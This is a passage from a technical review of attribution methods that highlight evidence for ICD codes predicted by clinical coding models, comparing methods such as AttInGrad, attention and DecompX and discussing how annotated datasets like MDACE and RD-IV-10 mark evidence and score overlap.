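AttInGrad can still fail when nearly all of a word's information has moved to another token's position. Suppose "hypertension" has an attention weight of 0.01 and an InputXGrad score of 0.60, while the comma after it has 0.70 and 0.05. The products are 0.006 and 0.035, so AttInGrad ranks the comma above the word, although InputXGrad alone would have ranked the word higher. Rollout passes the comma's weight back to the word, whereas AttInGrad only multiplies the two scores at the same position.

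Multiplying attention weights by gradients can also miss evidence that a record repeats. Repetition shrinks both the attention weight and the gradient at each mention, so their product shrinks even more. With five equally weighted mentions, each product could be about one twenty-fifth of the product for a lone mention, and all five could fall below the threshold.

### Special tokens

Edin and colleagues examined special tokens to find out why attention explained some models much worse than others. Special tokens, such as brackets, asterisks and line breaks, contain no letters or digits. They make up 32.2% of all tokens in the MDACE test set but only 5.8% of those in evidence spans, so a method that often highlights them is unlikely to match the evidence marked by the coders.

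The researchers trained ten models that differed only in seed and counted how many of the five highest-scoring tokens were special tokens. For both attention and AttInGrad, models with a larger share of special tokens had clearly lower F1. They also had lower comprehensiveness, so masking their top-scoring tokens changed the output less. InputXGrad varied much less between seeds. Its share of special tokens was closer to the share in the evidence spans and did not correlate with comprehensiveness.

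The comprehensiveness result helps explain the attention weights on special tokens. If the models needed the brackets and line breaks themselves, masking them should have lowered the codes' probabilities at least as much as masking words. The weaker effect suggests that label attention was using information from other tokens at those positions. Edin and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they did not trace where the information came from.

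They also tested whether AttInGrad works simply by filtering out special tokens. They set the scores of all special tokens to zero and measured F1 again. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across the ten seeds:

| Method | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.5 ± 5.4 | 40.2 ± 3.9 |
| InputXGrad | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 31.7 ± 1.2 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 4.4 | 42.4 ± 2.4 |

Filtering raised attention's score by 3.7 points, closing most of its 5-point gap with AttInGrad. It barely changed InputXGrad, which rarely favoured special tokens. Much of AttInGrad's advantage therefore seems to come from lowering the scores of punctuation and line breaks. Attention also became more consistent between seeds, as one would expect if the models differed in how much they stored at these positions.

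A gap of 2.2 points remains after filtering. Some of it may come from words such as "the", "with" and "of", which the filter leaves untouched. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that such words also hold a lot of context in generative models. Setting their scores to zero as well would test whether they contribute to the gap. The gap is smaller than the variation between seeds, so its size is uncertain.

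A developer could apply the filter to any coding model with very little extra work. But it only removes the comma from the highlight and does not identify the word whose information the comma held. AttInGrad's advantage may depend on the architecture. Edin and colleagues tested only PLM-CA, and they warn that results may differ for models whose last layer has several attention heads or a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output.

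### Tracing tokens through every layer

DecompX tries to recover the source of each position's information. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, identify three faults in earlier methods based on rollout. These methods reduce each token's influence to a single number at every layer, ignore the feed-forward networks between attention layers, and leave out the classifier. DecompX instead splits the vector at each position into one part for every input token *k*:

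**h**<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> **h**<sub>*i*←*k*</sub>

DecompX carries these parts separately through the encoder. This is straightforward in attention layers, which add up vectors using weights the model has already computed. In the feed-forward networks, DecompX replaces each activation function with a straight line through zero that gives the same output for the current input, so the parts still add up to the original vector.

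Modarressi and colleagues apply the method to classifiers that read one summary vector. It can be extended to PLM-ICD's label attention, where the score of token *k* for code *j* would be:

*s<sub>jk</sub>* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>ji</sub>* (**u**<sub>*j*</sub> · **h**<sub>*i*←*k*</sub>)

Suppose the comma has a label attention weight of 0.7 and a value of 3, of which 2.7 comes from "hypertension" and 0.3 from the comma itself. Then "hypertension" gets a score of 1.89 and the comma gets 0.21. The scores keep their signs and add up to the logit.

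The researchers tested DecompX by masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring the average fall in the predicted class's probability. A larger fall is better. For BERT, the results on two datasets were:

| Method | Film review sentiment | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| InputXGrad | 0.310 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.445 |
| ALTI (based on rollout) | 0.416 | 0.469 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.612 |

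DecompX also led on the other two datasets. All four datasets contained short, non-clinical English texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that DecompX may suit medical coding better than rollout, but they did not test it.

The method still treats the attention weights as fixed, so a token gets no credit for increasing the attention weight on a position. In their 2025 paper on GIM, Edin and colleagues criticise an earlier method for the same simplification, which they say may discard crucial information.

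Memory is a further obstacle for long records. *DePass* (2025), a later method for language models, also stores a vector for every pair of tokens. An undivided record of 3,072 tokens, with vectors of 768 numbers, would require about 7.2 billion numbers per layer, or 29 gigabytes at four bytes each. Splitting the record into chunks of 128 tokens would reduce this to about 1.2 gigabytes, because no token can influence a vector outside its chunk.

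## How human evidence is marked and overlap is scored

The F1 scores for attention, InputXGrad and AttInGrad depend on how MDACE's coders marked evidence and the rule for matching tokens, as well as on the attribution method. For example, if a coder marked only the first mention of hypertension, highlighting the second usually counts as an error.

### How coders marked MDACE

Cheng and colleagues hired two teams of two professional coders each. The inpatient team coded 302 charts and marked 3,934 evidence spans. The professional-fee team coded 52 of the same charts and marked 5,563 spans. Both teams used ICD-10-CM for diagnoses. The inpatient team used ICD-10-PCS for procedures, while the professional-fee team used Current Procedural Terminology (CPT).

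The coders followed their usual workflow. They read each chart from scratch, highlighted text in an annotation tool and attached a code to it. They could also see the codes the hospital had originally assigned. If they had not attached some of those codes to any text by the end, they could review the chart again. If they still found no support for a code, they left it without evidence.

The coders worked in ICD-10, which they knew better than ICD-9. A program then translated their codes into ICD-9 so that researchers could test models trained on MIMIC-III. Some ICD-10 codes have several possible ICD-9 counterparts, but for 92% of the inpatient spans, either the coders had verified the translation or the official mapping gave a single match.

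### Sufficient and complete evidence

Coders normally stop looking once they have enough text to justify a code. Cheng and colleagues let the inpatient team work this way and call the result sufficient evidence. The guidelines told these coders to move on once they felt comfortable with a code, though they could mark more evidence if it didn't slow them down much. The professional-fee team had to go through all the notes and mark complete evidence, meaning every passage that supports a code.

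The inpatient charts average 13.0 spans for 11.3 codes, or about 1.2 per code. The professional-fee charts average 107 spans for 31.4 codes, or about 3.4 per code.

When annotators mark only enough evidence to justify a code ("sufficient" evidence), an unmarked passage may support the code just as well as the marked one. An attribution method that highlights both passages gets a lower precision score, and one that highlights only the unmarked passage also gets a lower recall score. This problem affects most published scores, including those from Edin and colleagues, because they use the inpatient team's discharge summaries.

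### How well the coders agreed

Before starting the main work, the two coders on each team independently marked the same three charts. Cheng and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The coders then reviewed each other's work, and a supervisor settled whatever they still disputed:

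| | Inpatient | Professional fee |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 384 | 1,282 |
| Alpha before review | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Alpha after review | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Many of the initial differences arose because coders marked different passages with the same meaning. For the cardiac arrest code, one coder marked "Asystole" in the discharge summary and the other marked "cardiac arrest" in a consultation note, both of which are valid evidence. Coders also differed on whether to include symptoms and external causes of injury, which are not essential for billing. The professional-fee team scored lower partly because one coder lacked experience.

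The values after review show that coders can agree once they discuss their choices. The values before review are a better guide to how closely two coders would agree on a new chart without discussion, although three charts per team is a small sample.

### Missing codes and faulty spans

The inpatient team confirmed 2,370 (45.1%) of the 5,250 codes that the hospital had assigned to its charts. The professional-fee team confirmed 44.1%. Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations. More than 37% of the hospital stays lacked operative notes, so the coders could not support many procedure codes, which make up a third of the missing inpatient codes. Coding guidelines had also changed since the original coding. The researchers could not check the second explanation because they had no information on how the hospital had coded the charts.

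The mismatch makes MDACE harder for models trained on the hospital's codes. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, tested PLM-ICD on the same stays with both sets of codes. Of the model's eight most probable codes per stay, 78.0% matched the hospital's codes but only 55.3% matched MDACE's.

Some of the spans are also faulty. Coders sometimes left out modifiers, marking "effusions" where the full evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions". The annotation tool could not link separate pieces of text, so some spans contain irrelevant words in the middle and others lack part of the evidence. Beckh and colleagues found a span for a history of nicotine dependence that read only "in the distant past", without the words about smoking. Cheng and colleagues corrected what they could but expect that some errors remain.

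These errors affect the scores. If the coder marked only "effusions" in "bilateral pleural effusions", a model that highlights the whole phrase gets lower precision than one that highlights only "effusions", even though the whole phrase is the better highlight.

### From scores to highlights

One way to turn scores into highlights is to choose a threshold on annotated records. MDACE's inpatient charts are split into 181 for training, 60 for validation and 61 for testing. Cheng and colleagues try a range of thresholds on the validation records, keep the one with the highest F1, and apply it to the test records. Edin and colleagues do the same.

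So even a method trained without evidence spans uses some of them to set its threshold. Beckh and colleagues point out that this step fits the highlights to people's preferences about evidence. To use the method with another code system, a hospital would need some annotated records of its own or have to choose a threshold by eye.

The best threshold also depends on how much the coders marked. When Cheng and colleagues applied one of their attention-based models to all the notes in a chart, the best threshold was 0.06 for the inpatient team's evidence and 0.02 for the professional-fee team's. The lower threshold highlights more tokens, as expected when coders try to mark all the evidence.

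The attention weights for a code sum to one, so a threshold limits how many tokens can be highlighted. At a threshold of 0.07, the average for Cheng and colleagues' simplest attention method, at most 14 tokens can qualify. If a record mentioned hypertension in 15 tokens that shared the weight equally, each would have a weight of 0.067 and none would be highlighted.

The alternative is to highlight the *K* tokens with the highest scores. This needs no annotated records and never gives an empty highlight, but it highlights the same number of tokens for every code. With *K* = 5, precision cannot exceed 0.4 for a code with two marked tokens, and recall cannot exceed 0.5 for a code with ten. A larger *K* lowers the limit on precision further. Li and colleagues report results for 200 tokens per code on records where annotators had marked about 13 tokens per code, so even a perfect ranking would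 have had a precision of only about 7%.

### Measuring the overlap

For one code in one record, let *G* be the set of tokens that the coder marked and *H* the set that the software highlights. The vertical bars give the number of tokens in a set:

Precision = |*H* ∩ *G*| / |*H*|

Recall = |*H* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Intersection over union = |*H* ∩ *G*| / |*H* ∪ *G*|

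Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that the coder marked, and recall is the share of marked tokens that the software highlighted. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Intersection over union is the number of tokens that both the coder and the software selected, divided by the number that at least one of them selected. For a single code, it ranks sets of highlights in the same order as F1 because it equals F1 / (2 − F1).

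To get one score for a whole test set, Cheng and colleagues pool the token counts over all codes and records, so longer spans count for more. If the software finds five two-token spans but misses a twelve-token span, it has found five of the six spans, but its token recall is 10/22, or 45%.

Edin and colleagues therefore add several other measures:

- Span recall is the share of marked spans in which the software highlights at least one token.
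- Cover is the share of tokens highlighted within a marked span, counting only spans where the software found at least one.
- The empty rate is the share of explanations in which no token passes the threshold.
- The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds.

If a coder marks "right lower lobe pneumonia" and the software highlights only "lobe pneumonia", span recall is 100% and cover, counted in words, is 50%. Both measures are informative only alongside precision, because neither penalizes highlighting extra tokens. Software that highlighted the entire record would score 100% on both.

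Cheng and colleagues also measure exact span matches, where a run of highlighted tokens must begin and end where the coder's span does. The pneumonia example scores zero on this measure.

### The hypertension example

Suppose the tokeniser splits "hypertension" in the invented discharge summary into "hyper" and "tension". The coder marks only the first of the two mentions, so *G* has two tokens. The software highlights both mentions and "lisinopril", counted here as one token for simplicity, so *H* has five.

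Two of the five highlighted tokens are in the marked span, so precision is 0.4. Both marked tokens are highlighted, so recall is 1.0 and F1 is 0.57. Intersection over union is 0.4, and span recall and cover are both 100%.

A coder might accept four of the five highlighted tokens, since the second mention supports I10 as well as the first does. If the coder had marked both mentions, the same highlight would have had a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

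Cheng and colleagues introduced position-independent matching to reduce this problem. It counts a highlighted token or span as correct if its text matches the coder's evidence, wherever it occurs in the record. Cheng and colleagues don't specify whether a repeated string counts once or every time. Li and colleagues use the same measures, and their totals suggest it counts once. In one test, the annotators' 11,422 marked tokens fall to 8,160 under position-independent matching.

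Counting each distinct string once, the highlight consists of "hyper", "tension" and "lisinopril", and two of the three match. Counting every occurrence, four of the five match:

| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, by position | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Tokens, by text, each string once | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Tokens, by text, every occurrence | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
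| Whole spans, by position | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Whole spans, by text, each string once | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The difference is largest if the software highlights only the second mention. Matching by position then gives an F1 of 0 and matching by text gives an F1 of 1, although a coder would consider the highlight correct.

Matching by text can also accept bad evidence. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "hr", which can mean "heart rate" in one place and "hour" in another. A highlight on "hypertension" in "mother has hypertension" would also count as correct. If the matching uses pieces of words, the "hyper" in "hyperlipidemia" could match the "hyper" in "hypertension". A highlight on "HTN" would still count as wrong if the coder had marked "hypertension", because the wording differs.

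### Matches within a window

Beckh and colleagues argue that F1 and intersection over union suit benchmarks but tell a user little about how close a highlight is to the evidence. They assume that it is often enough to guide the coder's attention to the right area, and sort each explanation into one of five categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Empty | No token passes the threshold |
| Exact match | The highlighted and marked tokens are the same |
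| Proximate match | Every marked span has at least one highlighted token, and any extra tokens are within ten tokens of the evidence |
| Partial match | There is some overlap, but a marked span has no highlighted token or an extra token is outside the window |
| No match | The highlighted and marked tokens do not overlap |

The hypertension example is a partial match because the second mention is more than ten tokens after the first. These categories handle nearby extra words better than F1 does, but they do not solve the problem of repeated evidence.

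Like the other measures, they leave out codes that the model proposes wrongly, because those codes have no marked evidence. Cheng and colleagues score highlights for every code that the coders confirmed, whether or not the model proposed it. In practice, however, a coder using the software sees the wrong proposals but not the codes the model missed. Beckh and colleagues recommend at least reporting how many wrong proposals a model makes.

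### What the marked evidence looks like

If coders usually marked the words in a code's official description, software could find most evidence with a simple text search. Beckh and colleagues checked whether coders do this in MDACE. They reduced words to their basic forms, removed words such as "of", and calculated the share of the description's words that appeared in each evidence span. For I10, "Essential (primary) hypertension", a span reading "hypertension" would contain one of the three words, and "HTN" would contain none.

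Beckh and colleagues took the median overlap over all spans for each code. Most codes had a median close to zero. A smaller group, including snoring and pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart), had strong overlap, and they suggest that simple rules could handle such codes.

The variety of wording also differs between codes. The 133 spans for I10 have only eight different wordings, while the 20 spans for a history of nicotine dependence have 19. A model has much less repetition to learn from in the second case, and position-independent matching is less likely to help.

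Beckh and colleagues also checked whether the inpatient team's evidence was part of the professional-fee team's, as it should be if the professional-fee team marked everything. The two teams had annotated 118 notes in common and assigned 331 of the same codes in them. The inpatient team's sufficient evidence was a strict subset of the professional-fee team's complete evidence for only 55 of these codes, or 17%. If "strict" has its mathematical meaning, the 55 exclude codes for which both teams marked exactly the same text.

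Differences in where a span begins and ends could account for some of the rest. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that in charts with many notes, the professional-fee team may have marked most of the evidence but not all. "Complete" therefore describes the coders' instructions and doesn't guarantee that they marked everything.

Because the two teams marked evidence in some of the same notes, Beckh and colleagues warn against training on one team's evidence and testing on the other's without separating the records. Otherwise, the model could have seen the test documents during training.

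### RD-IV-10

Li and colleagues created RD-IV-10 to address several of MDACE's weaknesses. It contains 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The annotators received the codes the hospital had assigned and had to highlight all the words, phrases and sentences that supported them. Because they did not code the records from scratch, on average 93% of a record's codes match the hospital's.

| | RD-IV-10 | MDACE discharge summaries |
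|---|---|---|
| Documents | 150 | 354 |
| Code system used for annotation | ICD-10 | ICD-10, translated to ICD-9 |
| Codes per document | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| Spans per document | 35.9 | 14.1 |
| Tokens per span | 5.4 | 2.1 |

The MDACE column counts a summary twice if both teams annotated it. RD-IV-10 has about 2.4 spans per code, compared with 1.2 in MDACE, so a highlight on a repeated diagnosis is more likely to count as correct in RD-IV-10.

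The annotators were two people with medical degrees, not professional coders. One marked all 150 summaries, and the other checked a subset of codes in 13 of them. The F1 between their marks was 53.3 for tokens and 31.6 for whole spans. They often agreed on the relevant passage but not on where it began and ended. A model with a token F1 well above 53 on these records would match one annotator's habits more closely than the second annotator did.

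Some of the annotators' choices are also debatable. The evidence they marked for Z79.01, the code for long-term use of anticoagulants, includes Plavix, which is an antiplatelet, and antiplatelets have their own code, Z79.02. They also marked digoxin, a heart drug, as evidence for atrial fibrillation. Beckh and colleagues argue that a drug should not be the main explanation for a diagnosis. By that standard, "lisinopril" in the hypertension example is an error, but annotators who accept drugs as indirect evidence might mark it.

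In RD-IV-10, the annotators found evidence in the text for 2,223 of the 2,422 assigned codes. Li and colleagues attribute the other 199 mostly to errors in the hospital's coding. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *From Documents to Spans*, that the hospital's coders also used notes the dataset does not include. In either case, a model that proposes such a code has no correct passage to highlight.

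### MedicalBench and outpatient notes

MDACE mostly contains evidence that names a condition, whereas *MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on conditions that a reader must infer. For example, a body mass index of 37 indicates obesity even if the record never uses the word. The dataset pairs MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with codes, and the text supports the code in 352 of the 823 pairs.

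The difficult positive cases were codes that the hospital had assigned but that two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and o3, both rejected when asked whether the summary supported them. The negative cases were common codes and codes whose names resembled a correct one. Nine people with medical training annotated the cases, with two working independently on each pair of summary and code. They marked the supporting sentences and wrote a short justification, which another expert reviewed.

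In one case, the experts accepted a code for kidney failure because the patient was taking calcium acetate, valganciclovir and furosemide. No single drug establishes the diagnosis, but the combination strongly suggests it. A token-level method would have to highlight all three for a coder to follow the reasoning.

MedicalBench's negative pairs fill a gap in MDACE, which has no annotations for wrongly proposed codes. But the selection of cases makes MedicalBench unrepresentative of ordinary coding, where many conditions appear by name. It scores evidence by the share of marked sentences that a system retrieves, averaged over cases. The score doesn't penalize extra sentences, so a system that returned the whole summary would score 100%. To test attribution methods on MedicalBench, researchers would have to decide how many highlighted tokens make a sentence count as retrieved.

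Yang, Lyng and colleagues published the development data as *MIMIC-IV-Ext-MedicalBench* (2026). It has 405 pairs, 167 of them positive. They intend it for evaluation and advise against using it for large-scale training.

For outpatient visits, researchers have used ACI-Bench, which was originally built to test software that writes clinical notes. *KREL* (2026), a paper on coding with language models, describes it as linking sentence-level text spans to ICD codes. Zhang and colleagues confirm that experts assigned its codes twice, but used a language model to generate evidence for it. Anyone measuring plausibility with ACI-Bench should therefore check whether people or a language model marked the evidence in their version.

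### Spanish datasets

The Spanish collection CodiEsp predates MDACE by three years. Professional coders annotated 1,000 clinical case reports with codes from the Spanish version of ICD-10 and marked the supporting text (Miranda-Escalada, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2020, *Overview of automatic clinical coding*). The collection has 18,435 annotations and 3,427 distinct codes, several times as many as MDACE has. Its format also allows evidence in separate pieces, which MDACE's annotation tool did not allow.

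The case reports average only 411 tokens, so most would fit into a single BERT input. They are a poor test of how attribution works across chunks or over thousands of tokens.

Miranda-Escalada and colleagues report that coders agreed on 88.6% of diagnosis codes, 88.9% of procedure codes and 80.5% of the textual evidence. However, the website of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which organised the project, lists the 80.5% as agreement on codes. The Center states that two experts independently annotated 50 records. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they are not comparable with the alpha values for MDACE.

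In a competition based on CodiEsp, eight teams submitted systems that returned both codes and evidence. To be counted as correct, an answer needed the right code and the exact evidence. In the organisers' example, the coder had marked "dolores osteoarticulares" (osteoarticular pain) and a system returned the right code with only "osteoarticulares". The answer counted as wrong, although span recall would have given it full credit. The highest F1 listed in ODESIA's *Explainable AI*, a results page for the task, is 0.611. Because this score depends on finding the code as well as the exact evidence, it is not comparable with token F1 on MDACE.

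Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *DisTEMIST corpus* has another 1,000 Spanish clinical cases, with disease mentions linked to SNOMED CT, a detailed vocabulary of medical concepts. A program can translate many of these concepts into ICD-10 codes, but a mention of a disease is not always evidence for the code that a hospital would assign. Li and colleagues found this problem in a similar English dataset. In one record, the translation assigned the code for repeated falls to every mention of "fall", but the hospital had coded a single fall from slipping or tripping.

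## How closely the highlights match coders' evidence

On MDACE, the best attribution method for an ordinarily trained coding model reaches a token F1 of 41.5 out of 100. It highlights about four in ten of the tokens that coders marked, and about four in ten of its highlighted tokens are among those marked. The score is low partly because the coders often left equally good passages unmarked.

### Seven methods on the same ten models

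Edin and colleagues trained PLM-CA ten times with different seeds, using discharge summaries and their codes but none of the marked evidence. They scored the highlights on MDACE's 61 test records. The table gives averages over the ten models in percent, with standard deviations:

| Method | Token F1 | Span recall | Empty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 59.3 ± 5.4 | 3.0 ± 1.3 |
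| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 53.2 ± 7.4 | 21.1 ± 3.6 |
| Attention times its gradient | 34.8 ± 5.0 | 51.8 ± 4.8 | 16.0 ± 2.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 49.4 ± 3.0 | 5.2 ± 1.0 |
| InputXGrad | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 46.4 ± 3.6 | 9.5 ± 2.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 45.1 ± 2.5 | 9.1 ± 1.6 |
| Rollout | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 25.1 ± 2.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Random scores | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.7 | 64.7 ± 37.9 |

(In their separate test of special tokens, the researchers give 4.4 instead of 3.2 as the spread of AttInGrad's F1.)

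Random scores have a precision of only 0.4% because very little of a record is evidence for any one code. AttInGrad's precision is 40.7%, so a token it highlights is about a hundred times as likely as a randomly picked one to be marked as evidence. Rollout highlights 24% of the marked tokens, but it also highlights so much other text that its precision is 1.7%.

The difference between attention and AttInGrad is clearer in the empty rate than in F1. Attention leaves about one code in five without a highlight, so the coder would have to search the record unaided. AttInGrad leaves about one in 33. It also highlights more of each span it finds, on average 75% of the tokens, compared with 63% for attention.

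Some of attention's disadvantage comes from using one threshold for all codes. If the software instead highlights the five highest-scoring tokens for each code, an average of 1.6 of the five match the coders' evidence with AttInGrad, 1.4 with attention and 1.3 with InputXGrad. The methods rank in the same order, but a coder would hardly notice the difference on a single code.

### Which differences the test can support

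The F1 scores of Integrated Gradients, InputXGrad and DeepLIFT differ by at most 0.7 points, less than the variation between seeds for any of the three, so F1 is not a reason to prefer one of them. Integrated Gradients takes far more computation than the other two, and its clearest advantage here is a lower empty rate.

Attention's scores vary much more between seeds than InputXGrad's do. If the two methods' scores were independent and normally distributed, attention would score lower than InputXGrad in roughly one training run in six, even though it scores 5 points higher on average. A hospital uses one trained model, so it would need some annotated records to check whether that model is typical.

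The standard deviations across seeds also don't measure how much the scores would change with other patients, because all ten models explain the same 61 records. Beckh and colleagues count 586 cases to score in the test set. With that many independent cases, a span recall near 59% would have a standard error of about 2 points. The true standard error is probably larger because cases from the same record resemble one another.

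Edin and colleagues acknowledge that many of their experiments have low statistical power. They therefore repeated the comparison on 242 records. A model trained without marked evidence does not need MDACE's 181 training records, so they retrained on MIMIC-III alone and added those records to the test set:

| Method | F1, 61 records | F1, 242 records |
|---|---|---|
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 41.5 ± 1.6 |
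| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 36.4 ± 2.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 32.9 ± 1.7 |
| InputXGrad | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 0.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 31.5 ± 0.8 |

The larger set includes the original 61 records, so the two tests are not independent, but three quarters of the records are new. AttInGrad again leads attention by about 5 points, with half the spread. The lead is probably real for this architecture and this hospital. Attention also still leads the gradient methods on average, and the differences among the three gradient methods are still too small to matter.

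Some of the drop in spread may be due to chance. In both tests, training occasionally produced a model with far worse attention highlights than the others, and such outliers can change an average over ten seeds. Edin and colleagues conclude that evaluations of attention-based methods are fragile.

### Perturbation methods on one model

LIME and KernelSHAP were too slow to run on all ten models, so the comparison with perturbation methods uses a single seed:

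| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Span recall | Empty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 55.3 | 2.6 |
| Attention | 37.7 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 55.1 | 14.8 |
| LIME | 33.3 | 39.5 | 36.1 | 58.4 | 0.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 33.5 | 35.4 | 34.4 | 51.6 | 5.3 |
| Occlusion | 40.2 | 27.8 | 32.9 | 41.9 | 11.3 |
| InputXGrad | 32.8 | 29.8 | 31.3 | 42.7 | 12.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 24.7 | 19.0 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 29.9 |

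LIME ranks third on F1 but first on span recall, and it almost never leaves a code without a highlight. Its highlights overlap more of the marked passages than AttInGrad's do, but they also cover more unmarked text. They may be as good as AttInGrad's for a coder who only needs to be pointed to the right place, though they take much longer to compute.

Occlusion has nearly the same precision as AttInGrad but much lower recall. Occlusion tends to miss repeated evidence, which could explain this pattern, but the researchers did not check whether the missed passages were repeated.

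KernelSHAP's low F1 may partly reflect a poor threshold. Its five highest-scoring tokens contain 35.0% of the marked evidence, almost the same as DeepLIFT's 35.1%, although DeepLIFT has a higher F1 of 31.0. KernelSHAP also has the largest area under the precision-recall curve of any method, 38.9 against 35.7 for AttInGrad, which is hard to reconcile with its other results.

Small differences between these scores mean little because they come from one seed. Integrated Gradients scores 34.4 on this model but averages 31.9 over ten seeds, a difference larger than the gap between LIME and attention. Still, the results suggest that the extra computation does not improve overlap with the coders' evidence compared with a method that needs one backward pass per code.

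### Codes the model finds and codes it misses

The scores so far cover every code with marked evidence, including codes the model failed to propose. Edin and colleagues also scored found and missed codes separately, again averaging over ten seeds:

| Method | F1, found | F1, missed | Empty rate, found | Empty rate, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttInGrad | 43.9 | 35.7 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Attention | 39.6 | 27.7 | 9.1 | 47.2 |
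| Integrated Gradients | 33.7 | 27.8 | 1.3 | 13.6 |
| InputXGrad | 33.4 | 27.2 | 4.6 | 20.0 |

For missed codes, the highlights contain less of the coders' evidence but are about as accurate. AttInGrad's recall falls from 47.2% to 33.1%, while its precision falls only from 41.3% to 39.1%. Attention's precision rises from 35.1% to 40.1%, because nearly half of its highlights are empty and the rest are short.

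Beckh and colleagues found that, across all 50 models Edin's group had trained, a model was more likely to have missed a code when AttInGrad highlighted only a few words for it. The length of the coders' own evidence made little difference.

A fixed threshold may explain some of the empty highlights. Gradient scores computed from a code's predicted probability shrink when that probability is close to 0 or 1, so all the tokens could fall below a threshold that works for other codes.

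Even a faithful attribution method can have a low F1 on missed codes. If the model did not use the word "hypertension", the method should give that word a low score. Coders would not normally see highlights for missed codes, but these highlights account for part of AttInGrad's overall advantage over attention. It leads by 4.3 points on found codes and 8.0 on missed codes.

Coders would, however, also see highlights for wrongly proposed codes. These highlights have no score because MDACE has no marked evidence for those codes. The standard models reach a micro-F1 of 67.7 on the test records, so if precision and recall are about equal, nearly a third of the proposed codes are wrong by MDACE's standard. The highlights' F1 of 43.9 covers only correctly proposed codes, so it doesn't measure whether highlights for the wrong ones would help a coder reject them.

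### Exact matches, near matches and misses

Beckh and colleagues examined individual highlights from two of those 50 models, one trained on the coders' marked spans and one trained without them. They chose the model with the best explanations from each group and used AttInGrad for the highlights, so their results are closer to a best case than to an average.

The model trained on marked spans highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of the 586 test cases, compared with a span recall of 59% for the ten standard models. The choice of model explains some of the difference, but the first measure is also more lenient. It counts a case if the highlight overlaps any passage marked for the code, while span recall counts each passage separately.

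Exact matches were much rarer. Both models reproduced the coders' evidence exactly in the same 49 cases, about 8% of the total. The evidence in these cases was often a distinct term such as "anemia", "osteoarthritis" or "GERD" (gastroesophageal reflux disease). But "hypertension", also a distinct term, was highlighted exactly in only some cases.

Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, then read every case in which the highlighted and marked tokens did not overlap. They compared only the words, and accepted a highlight if it contained the same word as each marked token or a closely related one, such as "obese" for "obesity". They accepted 46% of these apparent misses for the model trained on marked spans and 53% for the other model. Counting the accepted cases as matches would raise the first model from 80% to just under 90%.

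That figure could be too high or too low. Like position-independent matching, the rule could reject valid evidence phrased differently or accept a word in the wrong context, because the reviewers did not look at the surrounding text. Beckh and colleagues say a more precise analysis would need experts.

The two models had the same type of match in 74% of cases. Where only the model trained on marked spans had an exact match, the other nearly always had a proximate or partial match and missed completely in only two cases. Most of these disagreements were about how much text to highlight.

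A code's probability does not reliably show how good its highlight is. For the model trained without marked spans, the average probability was 0.64 for exact matches, 0.71 for partial matches and 0.47 for misses, with standard deviations of 0.30 to 0.39. Many codes predicted with high probability therefore have highlights in the wrong place, so a coding tool could not reliably hide these highlights by showing evidence only for probable codes.

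### Repeated mentions, capitals and drugs

The models often highlighted the same information several times, such as "hypertension" in four places in one record. Beckh and colleagues suggest that software could remove duplicates after computing the scores. This would shorten the highlight but raise F1 only if the software kept the mention that the coder had marked. It would also remove passages useful to a reviewer who wants all the evidence.

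Words in capitals caused a different problem. The tokeniser splits "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", an excess of bilirubin in the blood, into nine tokens: HYP, ER, BI, LI, R, UB, IN, EM and IA. Neither model highlighted the relevant tokens. Because token F1 counts each token separately, missing this one word lowers recall more than missing four two-token mentions of "hypertension".

Lowercasing text before tokenising might help where records often use capitals, but a developer would have to check that the model still assigned codes as accurately. Removing punctuation is riskier because it would also alter terms such as "C. difficile". Abbreviations caused fewer problems than the researchers had expected, and the models correctly highlighted both "GERD" and "Gastroesophageal reflux".

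Some highlights contained only part of a word, such as "pirin" from "aspirin". Software can fix this by extending each highlight to the whole word. The scores stay the same, but the coder no longer has to work out what the fragment means.

Highlighted drug names are harder to judge. The models highlighted "ACE", from the name of a class of blood pressure drugs, along with "hypertension", and the antiviral acyclovir along with "shingles". According to Beckh and colleagues, a drug that the patient took before the hospital stay can indicate a disease without being the main evidence for it. They argue that a drug given after the diagnosis does not explain the diagnosis, because the treatment follows from it.

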